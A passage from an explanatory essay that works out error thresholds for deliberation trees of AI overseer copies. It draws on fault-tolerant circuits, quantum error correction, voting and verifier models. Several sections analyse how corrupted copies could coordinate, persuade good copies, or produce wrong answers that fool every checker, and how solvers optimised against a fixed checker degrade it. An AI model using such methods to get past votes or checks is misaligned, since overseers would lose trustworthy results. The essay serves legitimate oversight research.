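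The savings disappear if overseers are less reliable. At one failure per thousand calls, the same subtree fails 67% of the time, and a vote among three such subtrees fails even more often. With voting at every second level, the whole tree still fails about half the time. Voting at every level cuts its failure rate to 0.1%, but takes the full 754 million calls.

### Sharing answers

Most of those calls repeat work. If three copies receive the same question and split it in the same way, they ask the same ten subquestions. Each of them sends every subquestion to three more copies, so every subquestion gets nine answers. One level further down, every question gets 27. The obvious way to avoid this repetition is to store answers, so that an overseer who asks a question again gets the stored answer.

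If the store keeps one answer per question, voting above it can't correct an error in that answer. Suppose three copies each judge which of two transit designs costs more, and all three look up the same estimate of the construction cost. If the estimate is wrong, they will agree on a wrong answer. Now suppose 1,000 overseers need the same fact. If each asks a fresh copy that fails once in a million calls, there is about a 0.1% chance that someone gets a wrong answer, and it will usually be just one of them. If they all use a stored answer, the chance of an error is one in a million, but any error reaches all 1,000. The expected number of wrong answers is the same either way, but a later vote can only remove the scattered ones. An answer corrupted in the store would likewise reach everyone who looks it up.

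A better arrangement stores three independent answers to each question and gives all three to everyone who asks. The six-level tree then needs only 3.3 million calls. If overseers fail once in a million calls, the tree fails about four times in a million, which makes it nearly as reliable as the tree with fresh copies throughout.

If each node fails once in a thousand times, a tree that uses the shared store fails 96% of the time. The store holds three answers to each of 1.1 million questions, and for about three of those questions, two of the answers will be wrong. Every node that looks up one of those questions gets the same wrong majority, so the three copies one level up are wrong together, and so are the copies above them. With fresh subtrees, each of those copies would have had its own three answers.

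Storing more answers per question solves this. With seven, the failure rate returns to about 0.1%, using 7.8 million calls instead of 754 million. The number of answers needed grows with the logarithm of the number of questions, as it does for circuits. But sharing protects against errors only to the extent that the few stored answers are independent, and it works only if copies split questions in the same way, so that the answers one copy needs are already stored.

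### Error correction built from faulty parts

The discussion so far has covered only gate failures. Gács (1986), in *Reliable Computation with Cellular Automata*, pointed out that von Neumann had to assume that the wiring, including its bundles and shuffles, was immune to errors. In a deliberation tree, ordinary software could send out the questions and count the votes. But overseers decide what to ask and what to do with the answers, so some of the tree's organisation depends on its fallible parts.

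Gács studied a machine with almost no wiring, a row of identical cells that sometimes fail. Each cell's next state depends only on its own state and those of its two neighbours. So any scheme for correcting errors has to be stored in the cells' states, like software, where faults can damage it as easily as the data. Voting among neighbours doesn't seem to work, because once several adjacent cells are wrong, their votes reinforce each other's errors, and a cell at the edge of the group has no way to determine which side is right.

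His solution groups the cells into blocks. Each block runs a program that makes it behave like a single cell in a second, more reliable row. Blocks of those cells simulate a third row, and so on. *Reliable Cellular Automata with Self-Organization* (Gács, 2008) describes a later version in which the blocks repair themselves. The remains of a damaged block delete themselves, and its neighbours rebuild it. Each level reduces the error rate from ε to roughly ε², so squaring the size of the computation adds only about one level. The cells still have to fail less often than some fixed rate, but only the rule that each cell follows has to be perfect.

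Proofs of fault tolerance can require far lower error rates than the machines seem to need. In Andrei Toom's two-dimensional voting rule, each cell copies the majority of its northern, southwestern and southeastern neighbours. Gács reported in 1989 that the rule had been proved to preserve a stored bit at error rates up to about one in ten million, whereas computer experiments suggested that it keeps working up to about 5%.

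Gács also listed the assumptions his machines depend on. Faults are temporary, so a cell that fails obeys its rule again at the next step, and they occur independently, so they "do not conspire". These assumptions cover an overseer who misreads a table, but not a corrupted one who uses her answers to corrupt other copies.

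## What do the threshold theorems of quantum computing add?

In von Neumann's model, a faulty gate outputs the opposite of the correct value. The threshold theorems of quantum computing cover worse faults. Parts still fail at random, but an adversary may decide what the failed parts do, and some failures may come in clusters. A corrupted overseer is closer to one of these faults than to a gate that flips a bit.

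Quantum physicists also had to manage without von Neumann's main tool, voting among copies.

### Why quantum errors looked fatal

An ordinary bit hardly needs protection. Gottesman (2009), in *An Introduction to Quantum Error Correction and Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computation*, points out that a computer stores each bit in many electrons and returns it to the nearer of 0 and 1 after every step, so majority voting is already built into the hardware. A *qubit*, the quantum counterpart of a bit, may be a single particle. Physicists write its state as α|0⟩ + β|1⟩, where α and β are numbers. Measuring the qubit gives 0 with probability |α|² and 1 with probability |β|².

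Voting needs copies, and no physical process can copy a qubit whose state is unknown. Quantum processes are linear, so a process that turns |0⟩ into |00⟩ and |1⟩ into |11⟩ must turn α|0⟩ + β|1⟩ into α|00⟩ + β|11⟩. Two copies of the original state would be (α|0⟩ + β|1⟩)(α|0⟩ + β|1⟩), which also contains the terms αβ|01⟩ and αβ|10⟩, so the two results differ unless α or β is zero.

Checking a qubit for errors seemed just as hopeless, because measuring it leaves a plain 0 or 1 and destroys α and β. The errors are also continuous. A control pulse that lasts slightly too long leaves the qubit slightly off, and these deviations add up over many steps. Besides flipping between 0 and 1, a qubit can undergo a *phase flip*, which turns β into −β and has no counterpart in an ordinary bit.

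### Finding errors without reading the data

The solution is to measure how qubits relate to each other instead of what each one holds. For example, the state α|0⟩ + β|1⟩ of one qubit can be encoded in three qubits as α|000⟩ + β|111⟩. These aren't three copies of the original, because none of them has the original state on its own. We can then measure whether the first and second qubits agree, and whether the second and third agree. Both pairs agree in |000⟩ and in |111⟩, so the measurements give no information about α or β and leave them intact.

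If the second qubit flips, the state becomes α|010⟩ + β|101⟩, and both comparisons come out as "differ". The results of such comparisons are called the *syndrome*, and here they locate any single flip:

| First and second | Second and third | Qubit to flip back |
|---|---|---|
| Agree | Agree | None |
| Differ | Agree | First |
| Differ | Differ | Second |
| Agree | Differ | Third |

This code fails when two qubits flip. If the first and second both flip, the syndrome indicates that the third did, and the correction flips that one too, leaving all three wrong. Correcting phase flips requires a second layer of encoding. Peter Shor's nine-qubit code uses three groups of three qubits. It compares qubits within each group to find bit flips and compares the signs of whole groups to find phase flips.

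Measuring the syndrome also makes continuous errors correctable. If a faulty pulse shifts a qubit's phase by an angle θ, the result is a combination of "no error" and "full phase flip", and the measurement forces one or the other. With probability sin²(θ/2) the result is a full flip, which the syndrome identifies. Otherwise the error vanishes. For a shift of 0.2 radians, about 11 degrees, the full flip happens 1% of the time. Gottesman shows that correcting bit flips and phase flips is therefore enough to correct every other error on the same number of qubits.

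Overseers can make comparisons like these. Someone can check that the construction, maintenance and disruption costs of a transit line add up to the reported total without knowing what any of them should be. But converting small errors into all-or-nothing ones depends on quantum measurement. If a cost estimate is 3% too low, comparing it with another estimate doesn't make it either correct or obviously wrong.

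### Codes within codes

By the quantum threshold theorem, a quantum computation of any length can run reliably if its parts fail at less than some fixed rate. Dorit Aharonov and Michael Ben-Or proved it in the second half of the 1990s, in *Fault Tolerant Quantum Computation with Constant Error*. Emanuel Knill, Raymond Laflamme and Wojciech Zurek also proved it in those years, as did Alexei Kitaev. The proofs use *concatenation*, which encodes each qubit in a code block with the code again.

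Start with a code that corrects one error, and replace each gate with a *gadget*, a small circuit that does the gate's job on encoded qubits and then corrects errors. A well-designed gadget fails only if at least two of its parts fail. If each part fails with probability p and the gadget has A pairs of parts, it fails with probability at most Ap². Writing p_th for 1/A, this is

p₁ ≤ p_th × (p/p_th)².

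Next, build a larger gadget in which every part is itself one of these gadgets. It fails only if two of them fail, so the ratio to the threshold is squared again. After k levels,

p_k ≤ p_th × (p/p_th)^(2^k).

The table assumes a threshold of 1% and compares parts with failure rates of 0.1% and 2%.

| Levels of coding | Bound when p/p_th = 0.1 | Bound when p/p_th = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10⁻³ | 0.02 |
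| 1 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.04 |
| 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.16 |
| 3 | 10⁻¹⁰ | Above 1 |
| 4 | 10⁻¹⁸ | Above 1 |

With the better parts, four levels are enough to run a trillion gates with less than a one-in-a-million chance of failure. Squaring the length of the computation adds about one level, as in Gács's blocks of cells. Each level multiplies the number of parts by a fixed factor, so the number of parts per gate grows as a power of the logarithm of the computation's length.

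With the worse parts, each level adds more opportunities for failure than it removes. But the formula gives only an upper bound on the failure rate. A bound above 1 is uninformative at that error rate, and the true threshold may be higher than p_th.

*Experimental validation of a compact fault-tolerant architecture for trapped ions* (2026) reports one step of concatenation on real hardware. The experimenters encoded a ten-qubit code again, using twenty qubits in all. The error rate per round of correction fell by a factor of 4.52.

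### Correcting errors with faulty parts

The parts that measure syndromes and correct errors can fail too. *Quantum accuracy threshold for concatenated distance-3 codes* (Aliferis, Gottesman and Preskill, 2006) therefore distinguishes a *fault*, a part doing the wrong thing, from an *error*, a damaged qubit. If the code corrects one error per block of qubits, a single fault must never cause two errors in the same block.

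This is difficult because a gate that acts on two qubits can pass an error from one to the other. One solution is to connect each qubit in one block only with the qubit in the same position in the other block. An error may still spread to the other block, but each block then contains just one error, which its own correction step can remove. If a single helper qubit interacted with every qubit in a block, one fault in the helper could damage several of them.

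An old error can also combine with a new fault. If a block already contains one error when it enters a gadget, a single fault in the gadget may add a second. Aliferis and his co-authors handle this by grouping each gadget with the correction steps just before it and counting the faults in the whole group. If the group has only one fault, either the fault is in a correction step and the gadget is sound, or it is in the gadget and the gadget's inputs are clean. The damage is correctable in both cases. Neighbouring groups overlap, so one fault can be counted in both, and much of the proof shows that this is no worse than a single failure. Knill, Laflamme and Zurek had used a similar criterion for codes that correct one error, but hadn't proved it.

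Proved thresholds are so low because a gadget contains so many pairs of parts. A gadget with 1,000 parts has 499,500 pairs, which gives a threshold of about two in a million. But many pairs do no harm even when both parts fail. Aliferis and colleagues used a computer to find the harmful pairs, and so proved that the threshold is at least 2.73 × 10⁻⁵, or about one failure in 37,000 operations. They cite numerical work by Knill that suggests a threshold of about 3%, roughly a thousand times higher. An overseer who fails to meet a proved threshold might therefore still be good enough in practice.

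The theorem also requires gates that can work in parallel, because qubits decay while idle, and a supply of fresh qubits to replace damaged ones. These requirements are easier for a deliberation tree to meet, because stored text doesn't decay and every call can start with a fresh copy of the overseer. The third requirement is an ordinary computer that interprets the syndromes without error. If that computer is as faulty as the other components and the answer has to be a single bit, the final error can't fall much below ε, which is the same problem von Neumann had with the last gate.

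Faults are harder to contain in a deliberation tree than in a quantum circuit, because a corrupted answer may persuade the overseer who reads it, making her a second fault. Damaged data never breaks a quantum gate, so an error can spread through a circuit without creating new faults. This difference counts against letting every overseer read all three stored answers to a question, since one persuasive corrupted answer could mislead them all. Under the quantum rule, each overseer would read a different answer, so a corrupted answer could mislead only one of them.

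### Malicious and correlated faults

The threshold proved by Aliferis and his co-authors holds when each part fails independently with probability ε and an adversary then chooses what all the failed parts do. The failed parts can even share a memory and coordinate, because the proof depends on where the faults are and assumes that each does as much damage as it can. In *Resilient Quantum Computation*, Knill, Laflamme and Zurek likewise describe their errors as the most adversarial that still satisfy independence.

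So the theorem still holds if some copies choose the most damaging answer, provided that copies are corrupted at random and the corruption can't spread. It doesn't cover an attacker who can pick which copies to corrupt.

Independence can be relaxed as well. A common definition, given in the tutorial *Quantum error correction and fault tolerance* (2026), is *local stochastic noise*. For every choice of r parts,

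P(all r parts fail) ≤ p^r.

Independent failures satisfy this condition, and so do some correlated ones. If p is 1%, two parts may always fail together, provided they do so at most once in 10,000 steps. For thirty parts the limit is once in 10⁶⁰ steps, so in practice they must never all fail together.

This definition allows very few failures with a common cause. Suppose that, once in a billion steps, some event makes thirty parts fail at once. The smallest p that satisfies the definition is then the thirtieth root of one in a billion, or about 50%. The noise therefore counts as far above any threshold, even though each part fails extremely rarely. A blind spot shared by copies of one overseer would have the same effect.

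Adversarial faults are also dangerous when a machine uses *postselection*, which means keeping only the runs in which the checks find nothing wrong. *Accuracy threshold for postselected quantum computation* describes how an adversary can exploit this. Suppose a machine has 2,000 parts that each fail 1% of the time. Only about two runs in a billion contain no faults. Two particular parts both fail in one run in 10,000, and the adversary can then use them to produce a wrong answer that passes every check, while making the other failed parts behave normally. If faults in all other runs set off the checks, sabotaged runs outnumber clean ones by more than 50,000 to one among the runs that are kept. Ordinary error correction avoids this problem because it repairs faulty runs instead of discarding them. A deliberation tree that reruns any answer a checker rejects could have the same weakness as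 postselection, if corrupted copies can coordinate.

### Google's surface-code experiment

The *surface code* arranges qubits in a square grid, with measuring qubits between them that compare neighbours. A code's *distance*, d, is roughly the number of single-qubit errors needed to turn one valid encoded state into another, and the code can correct (d−1)/2 of them. Surface codes grow by enlarging the grid instead of nesting codes. Below the threshold, increasing the distance by two multiplies the error rate by about p/p_th.

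Google Quantum AI (2024), in *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* (published in *Nature* in 2025), tested this at distances 3, 5 and 7 on a superconducting processor. The logical error rate fell by a factor of 2.14 each time the distance increased by 2, which implies that the physical errors were at about half the threshold rate. At distance 7, the code used 101 qubits and failed in 0.143% of correction cycles. The encoded qubit lasted 2.4 times as long as the best physical qubit in it.

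The team looked for rarer failures by running a *repetition code*, which protects against only one type of flip and so reaches much lower error rates with the same number of qubits. Between distances 5 and 11, each step reduced the error rate by a factor of 8.4. The improvement slowed beyond distance 15 and stopped at an error rate of about 10⁻¹⁰ per cycle. Had each step kept reducing the rate by the same factor, it would have fallen 200-million-fold between distances 11 and 29.

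The team traced the failures at the highest distances to six bursts of errors in 20 billion cycles, or about one an hour. Each burst struck about thirty neighbouring qubits and took hundreds of cycles to fade. A larger code doesn't help if a single event can overwhelm the checks across much of it. On an earlier processor, bursts arrived about every ten seconds and kept the error rate from falling below about 10⁻⁶. The team attributes the improvement to a change in the qubits' superconducting junctions, which blocked most of the damage.

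The cause of the remaining bursts was unknown at first. Kurilovich, Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Error Bursts in a Gap-Engineered Superconducting Qubit Array*, monitored sixty qubits and found that ionizing radiation striking the chip shifts the frequencies of many of them at once for about a millisecond. When they ran a repetition code beside the monitored qubits, it detected errors at the same times and places as the frequency shifts.

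Correlated errors can also do more harm than their frequency suggests. Google's qubits sometimes leak into a state that is neither 0 nor 1, and a leaked qubit disturbs its neighbours until it is reset. Removing this leakage from the data qubits lowered the rate of detected errors by only 12% but increased the code's error reduction per step by 35%.

### The experiments in late 2026

Error correction now works below the threshold on several kinds of hardware. Harvard Gazette's *A potential quantum leap* (2025) reports this for a system of 448 neutral atoms, and *Demonstration of Logical Error Suppression in a Surface Code Memory* (2026) found that errors fell as the code distance increased on an IBM processor available over the cloud. In *Reinforcement learning control of quantum error correction* (2025), Google reduced its distance-7 error rate to 0.077% per cycle, partly by having a learning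 program adjust the processor's controls in response to the errors the code detected.

The largest advance came from Quantinuum, which uses trapped ions. Lavasani, Reed and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold*, tested colour codes, a related family, at distances 3, 5 and 7. The error rate fell about twelvefold with each increase in distance, to five in a million per cycle at distance 7. They also ran logic gates on encoded qubits at distances 3 and 5, and the error rate fell about ninefold between the two.

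The number of qubits needed depends heavily on how far the error rate is below the threshold. If both trends continued, reaching one error in ten billion cycles would take a surface code of distance 51, with 5,201 qubits, at Google's 2024 error rates. Quantinuum's colour code would need distance 17 and 433 qubits.

It is less certain that the trends will continue. Quantinuum's distance-7 figure comes from three failures in 29,000 runs of twenty cycles each. Lavasani and colleagues found no significant correlations between errors more than one cycle apart, but 580,000 cycles are far too few to reveal an event as rare as Google's bursts, which occurred about once every three billion cycles.

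Google has since found another correlated error. *Resolving and Suppressing Temporally Correlated Noise in Quantum Error Correction* (Eickbusch, Noll and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which adding cycles, rather than qubits, should reduce the error rate. At first each extra cycle roughly halved the rate, but after about ten cycles each one reduced it by only about 10%. Some qubits were heating into a high-energy state that the existing leakage removal didn't target. They stayed there for around ten cycles and disrupted the neighboring checks in each one. Ordinary errors hide this effect in codes of distance 7 or less, but the team expects it to dominate at distances of 11 to 13 unless engineers remove it.

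They solved this by making the qubits alternate between holding data and measuring, so that each one gets a full reset every two cycles. This produced about ten times as many errors at ten cycles, but at sixty cycles the error rate was a hundred times lower, at most 3.2 × 10⁻⁸. A single radiation burst caused the remaining failures. Eickbusch and colleagues think that runs of more than about 1,000 cycles could outlast such bursts, which usually fade within a millisecond. Asking an overseer's copies again later wouldn't help, because her blind spot doesn't fade.

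## Does a deliberation tree have an error threshold?

A deliberation tree can have an error threshold only if it contains redundancy, and splitting a question into subquestions doesn't provide any. The three signals entering von Neumann's majority gate are copies of one another, so two good ones can outvote a bad one. When an overseer asks ten different subquestions, no answer can replace another, and she may need all ten to be right.

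*Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (He, 2026) points out that extra inputs help a noisy gate because they are redundant copies. Extra branches in a tree of AI agents do different work, so they only add to the number of answers that must be right. The point about redundant copies is true of gates that correct errors, but not of gates that compute. A tree that only splits questions resembles a fault-tolerant machine with the votes left out.

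He's model tracks how many facts found at the bottom of a tree reach the root. An agent that receives b facts keeps each with probability r(b). If b × r(b) = 1, every agent passes on one fact on average, and the expected number that reaches the root is one, whatever the tree's size or shape. Evans and Schulman's limit for noisy circuits has the same form, with the number of inputs multiplied by the fraction of information that survives each gate. But a tree of agents has no copies from which to restore a lost fact. In the model, each extra level multiplies the number of surviving facts by a factor that can't exceed one.

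The paper still finds depth useful because it gives the root less to read. Suppose there are 10,000 items, each with a 0.1% chance of being wrong. An agent that reads them all has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of encountering no errors. If 100 agents summarise 100 items each, the root reads only 100 summaries, and He's formula gives a 90% chance that all of them are right. However, the formula assumes that a summary is no more likely to be wrong than a single item. If one wrong item makes a summary wrong, 9.5% of the summaries are wrong and the root's chance of encountering no errors is again about 1 in 22,000, so something below the root has to remove the errors.

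### Reliability amplification

Christiano proposes removing them by vote. Three agents, which in a deliberation tree would be three copies of the overseer, talk for a while and then each propose an action. Every agent approves or rejects each proposal, and a random draw picks among the proposals with the most approvals.

In Christiano's model, each copy is corrupted with probability ε. If none of the three copies is corrupted, the result is good. If two or three are, he counts the vote as lost, but this happens with probability only 3ε² − 2ε³. The important case is exactly one corrupted copy, which has probability about 3ε. Choosing a proposal at random would then pick the bad one a third of the time, so the failure rate would still be about ε. The vote helps only if good copies are better than chance at recognising good proposals, or at recognising each other.

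Suppose two good copies approve their own proposal and each other's, while the corrupted copy approves only its own. The good proposals get two approvals each and the bad one gets one, so it loses. If one good copy also approves the bad proposal, all three are tied and it wins a third of the time. If both approve it, it wins outright. If each good copy is fooled with probability m, independently, the bad proposal wins with probability

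q = m² + (2/3)m(1−m).

The vote then improves on a single overseer as long as m is below 41%.

### Deriving a threshold

Christiano didn't calculate an error threshold, but his assumptions are enough to derive one. In the best case, two good copies always defeat a bad one, so for small ε a vote turns the failure rate ε into 3ε². Now let an overseer combine N answers that have each been through a vote, and suppose that any bad answer spoils the result. The new failure rate is

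ε′ = 3Nε².

This is lower than ε only if ε is below 1/(3N). With ten subquestions, the threshold is 1/30, or 3.3%. The table repeats the step for one starting rate below the threshold and one above it.

| Rounds | Failure rate from 0.01 | Failure rate from 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.003 | 0.075 |
| 2 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.17 |
| 3 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.85 |
| 4 | 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Above 1 |

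A figure above 1 means the approximation no longer holds. The exact calculation puts the threshold at about 3.5%, so 5% is too high either way.

Each round adds a level to the tree, but the threshold stays at 1/30 whether the tree has a thousand calls or a billion. The threshold falls as each overseer combines more answers, from 17% with two subquestions to 0.33% with a hundred. Evans and Schulman's gates, by contrast, tolerate more noise as they get more inputs. Splitting questions into fewer parts raises the threshold but makes the tree deeper.

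The first vote also has to come before the first combination. If three overseers each combine ten unchecked answers and then vote on the results, the failure rate is 3(Nε)², and the threshold falls to 1/(3N²), or 1 in 300. An overseer who fails 1% of the time is above that threshold, so the failure rate rises to 3% after one round and 27% after two. Christiano's 2016 code puts the vote directly before the splitting step, which gives the better threshold.

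A single vote at the end of a large tree is far worse, because N is then the number of calls in the whole tree. For the six-level tree with 1.1 million calls, the final answer would be more reliable than a single call only if ε were below about one in 3.7 trillion.

### The floors

These calculations leave out some failures. Christiano notes that the reliability of the human and of the learning procedure limits what his method can achieve. The human who combines the answers may fail after the vote, and training adds errors after that. Write c for the total that enters each round in these two ways. With ten subquestions,

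ε′ = c + 30ε².

To find where the failure rate settles, set ε′ equal to ε. The solutions are

ε = (1 ± √(1−120c))/60,

and they exist only if c is at most 1/120, or 0.83%. If c is 0.1%, any starting rate below 3.2% settles at 0.103%. If c is 1%, the failure rate keeps growing however reliable the first model was. For N subquestions, the limit on c is 1/(12N).

The equation also describes a tree without training, in which every overseer puts each subquestion to three fresh copies and votes on the answers. Here, c is the overseer's failure rate. Overseers who fail less than 0.83% of the time can sustain a tree of any depth, if voting adds no further errors. The final answer is still slightly less reliable than a single call because, as with von Neumann's last gate, nothing corrects the last overseer's errors.

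### When a bad proposal wins the vote

The best case assumed that a corrupted copy never wins against two good ones. If it wins with probability q, votes with one corrupted copy contribute 3qε to the failure rate, and the result for small ε and q is roughly

ε′ = 3Nqε + 3Nε².

For small ε, the first term is larger. The failure rate can improve only if q is below 1/(3N), however small ε is. With ten subquestions, two good copies have to defeat a bad one more than 29 times out of 30. In the approval vote described above, that means each good copy can approve the bad proposal at most 4.9% of the time.

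A deliberation tree's error threshold depends partly on how well it recognises bad proposals. Good judgement and a low failure rate can't fully replace each other. The threshold for ε is about 1/(3N) − q, so it falls from 3.3% to about 1.3% if q is 2%, and to zero if q is 3.3%. If q is 5%, every round multiplies the failure rate by at least 1.5, even if it starts at one in a trillion.

More voting loosens this requirement. Three groups of three copies can each vote, and a second round can choose among the three winners. When ε is small, each round multiplies the failure rate by 3q, so two rounds multiply it by 9q². If q is 10%, this factor is 0.09, and combining ten such answers raises it to 0.9. The failure rate now falls, though slowly, and each answer takes nine copies. With enough rounds, any q below one third is low enough, provided that a proposal that fooled one group is no more likely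 to fool the next. Christiano thought a reduction by some constant factor was more likely than the best-case squaring, and hoped the factor would be large.

*Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) proves a similar result for models that solve a problem step by step. If one comparison picks the sound proposal with probability 1/2 + σ, the majority of r comparisons is wrong with probability at most e^(−2rσ²). Any positive σ is enough in principle, but when σ = 0.1, it takes 691 comparisons for this bound to guarantee an error probability below one in a million. The result also requires that someone has proposed a sound step, which may not happen on a question that is too hard for the overseers.

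The size of q depends on who is arguing. An honest copy that misread a table won't defend its figure very cleverly, but a corrupted copy can use the discussion before the vote to persuade both of the others. Christiano therefore assumed that the copies have roughly equal abilities. He didn't expect any scheme to work if one is a malicious superintelligence and the other two are friendly humans. Even a corrupted copy that can't win may do harm by approving the worse of the two good proposals. The good copies can compensate by favouring the better one, unless the worse one's flaws are too subtle for them to notice.

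Christiano's scheme also has to work when a task takes several actions. If the copies choose a proposal because of the long-term plan behind it, only the copy that made the plan may know how to continue, and the others couldn't replace that copy if it failed later. He therefore wanted the copies to agree on a shared plan as well, so that any of them could continue it.

### The cost in capability

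Voting uses up thinking time as well as calls. An overseer who has to argue about three proposals has less time to work on her own. Christiano's condition for overall progress weighs this loss against what splitting gains:

Δ′/log R′ > Δ/log R.

Reliability amplification divides the failure rate by R and lowers capability by Δ, while capability amplification multiplies the failure rate by R′ and raises capability by Δ′. With base-10 logarithms, the left side is the capability gained for each tenfold increase in the failure rate, and the right side is the capability lost for each tenfold decrease.

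With ten subquestions, R′ is 10 and log R′ is 1. If a corrupted copy wins 10% of the votes in which it faces two good ones, R is 1/(3q), or 3.3, and log R is 0.52. The capability lost to a vote may then be at most about half of what a round of splitting adds. If the corrupted copy wins 20% of those votes, the limit falls to 22%.

In the best case, where a vote turns ε into 3ε², R is 1/(3ε). This grows as ε shrinks, so the condition holds for any Δ if ε is small enough. For example, suppose a vote removes as much capability as three rounds of splitting add. One vote followed by four rounds of splitting then gives a net gain in capability and changes the failure rate from ε to 3ε² × 10⁴, which is lower than ε if ε is below 1 in 30,000.

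Christiano also required the process to be efficient enough to serve as a training signal. He thought it quite plausible, but not certain, that some procedure would meet these conditions.

### Thresholds for checking

An overseer can also check an answer without comparing it to other proposals. Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, calculates how much reliability such checks can add. A *verifier* accepts right answers with probability β and wrong ones with probability α. By Bayes' rule, each acceptance multiplies the odds that the answer is right by

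Λ = β/α.

In Aksu's example, a solver is right 55% of the time, and the verifier accepts 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, so Λ is 4. An answer that passes one check is right 83% of the time, and one that passes five is right 99.92%. The threshold is Λ = 1, where the verdict carries no information. A verifier with Λ below 1 is still useful, because one can reverse its verdicts.

Aksu then applies this to a tree four levels deep in which every problem splits into three, giving 121 nodes. If the solvers at the bottom are right 55% of the time and combining works 90% of the time, a tree without checks is right 15% of the time with one level of splitting and 0.3% of the time with two. With Λ = 4, seven checks at every node are enough to make the four-level tree right at least 99% of the time. The number of checks per node grows with the logarithm of the number of nodes, as redundancy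 does in fault-tolerant circuits.

If each overseer fails once in a hundred calls, Aksu's formula requires eleven such checks on each answer to reduce the failure rate of the six-level tree of 1.1 million calls to 1%. But a right answer has only an 8.6% chance of passing all eleven, so an overseer would have to attempt each question about twelve times.

This threshold looks far more generous than 1/(3N), since any verifier that is better than guessing meets it. Such a weak verifier is enough because the number of checks can grow, just as stacking votes raised the limit on q to one third. Aksu's paper also shows that majority voting works when there is a single right answer and copies are right more than half the time, so its conclusion that deep trees can stay reliable only with an informative verifier is too strong.

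Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, prove related results for a chain of steps. They show that without any feedback about correctness, the number of attempts per step may have to grow with the logarithm of the chain's length, as it does in tasks where a wrong step leaves no trace in later steps. A perfect verifier removes this extra factor. If the verifier can check several steps at once and send the work back to the last correct point, the interval between checks that minimizes total calls is about √(c_v/ε) steps, where c_v is the number of calls per check and ε is the probability that a step fails. If a check takes one call and a step fails once in 10,000 times, the interval is 100 steps. The accumulated error is then about 1%, or √ε, which is similar to what Pippenger advised for noisy circuits.

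### Whether overseers are good enough verifiers

Aksu's formula requires each check to add new evidence, meaning that the checks are independent given whether the answer is right or wrong. This fails if some wrong answers are more convincing than others. Suppose one wrong answer in five fools every checker and the rest fool none. The verifier still accepts 20% of wrong answers on average, but repeating the check doesn't lower that rate.

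| Checks passed | Right answers if checks are independent | Right answers if one wrong answer in five fools everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 55% |
| 1 | 83% | 83% |
| 3 | 98.7% | 76% |
| 5 | 99.92% | 67% |
| 7 | 99.995% | 56% |

The only wrong answers left after the first check are the convincing ones, and they pass every time. Each further check rejects a fifth of the right answers and none of the wrong ones. This violates Zhao and colleagues' condition that a wrong answer must be less likely to pass than a right one.

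A corrupted overseer would look for such answers. Aksu therefore replaces α with the highest rate at which a solver could get wrong answers accepted if it tried. If that rate equals β, the check adds nothing, however well it works on honest mistakes. Aksu considers proof checkers and type systems safe in this respect, unlike many learned reward models. The companion report, *Maestro Order* (2026), warns that Λ falls towards 1 when solvers are optimised against a fixed checker. Distillation could cause this without any corruption, because a model trained on answers that passed the checks may learn what gets past the checkers as well as what is right.

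Overseers also make mistakes when they carry out checks. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) therefore uses two error rates, one for how often a check passes a false claim and one for how often the overseer performs the check incorrectly. Both rates have to come from the particular application. In a deliberation tree, the people checking are overseers too, so the second rate is unlikely to be much lower than the rate of the failures they are supposed to correct.

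Some questions may have no reliable check. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of judging how much an experiment reveals about whether an AI system is scheming (secretly working against its developers). Splitting a large assessment produces subquestions like this one, on which experts may disagree. According to the paper, splitting is still useful if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but how often that is true in alignment research is an open question.

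### Thresholds for overlapping checks

Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik (2026), in *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents*, study a different kind of redundancy. Their agents work on many small true-or-false claims, and each verifier tests several claims together. A claim can belong to more than one test, so one test can help resolve a claim that another leaves uncertain.

One of their examples is a four-step proof that the sum of two even numbers is even. In the third step, 2k + 2j wrongly becomes 2(k + j + 1). One agent examines each step, and three further tests cover steps 1 to 3, steps 2 to 4, and steps 1 and 4. Suppose the agents for steps 3 and 4 can't decide, and the test of steps 2 to 4 runs out of time. The test of steps 1 and 4 passes, so step 4 is valid. The test of steps 1 to 3 fails, and the agents have already confirmed steps 1 and 2, so the flaw must be in step 3.

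If the agent for step 2 had also been undecided, the failed test couldn't have shown whether step 2 or step 3 was wrong. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik call a group of claims that remains unresolved in this way a *certificate-stopping set*. They prove that designers can eliminate all such groups up to a chosen size by adding suitable tests.

Their main tool, *density evolution*, comes from the theory of error-correcting codes. It calculates what share of the claims is still undecided after each round of messages in a very large network. The simplest case is a test that can work out any one missing claim from the others, as one can work out a missing cost from the other costs and the total. Suppose that each claim belongs to three tests, each test covers six claims, and the tests themselves never fail. If agents are undecided with probability e, the share x of undecided messages from claims to tests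 changes to

x′ = e(1 − (1−x)⁵)²

in the next round. A message remains undecided only if the agent couldn't decide and neither of the claim's two other tests can fill the gap. The threshold is e = 42.9%. If agents are undecided 40% of the time, the tests eventually settle almost every claim. At 45%, about 32% of the claims stay undecided forever.

The full model also includes tests that give no result and messages that get lost. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik prove that no single error rate can represent all three kinds of failure, so improving one isn't interchangeable with improving another. They also prove that in very large networks, their method leaves as few claims undecided as any method that uses only local messages and never certifies a false claim.

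A threshold above 40% is possible because, in this model, an agent or test may give no verdict but never gives a wrong one. The paper explicitly excludes confident errors and correlated failures. Tan, Ho and Chuang gave noisy gates a similar advantage by reserving a third value for flagging errors.

Parts of a deliberation tree could meet this assumption. A proof checker can examine a formal argument, and an overseer can say that she doesn't know, as in the shortest-route task. But a mistaken overseer often doesn't realise that she should say she doesn't know, and a corrupted overseer has no reason to say it.

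An ordinary deliberation tree also lacks the overlapping tests. Each answer goes only to the overseer who asked for it, so no one compares it with answers from other branches. In the transit example, a designer could add an overseer who checks whether the construction estimate in one branch fits the disruption estimate in another. This check takes extra calls, and it works only if the two estimates are related closely enough for one to reveal an error in the other.

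## What changes when the components answer in words?

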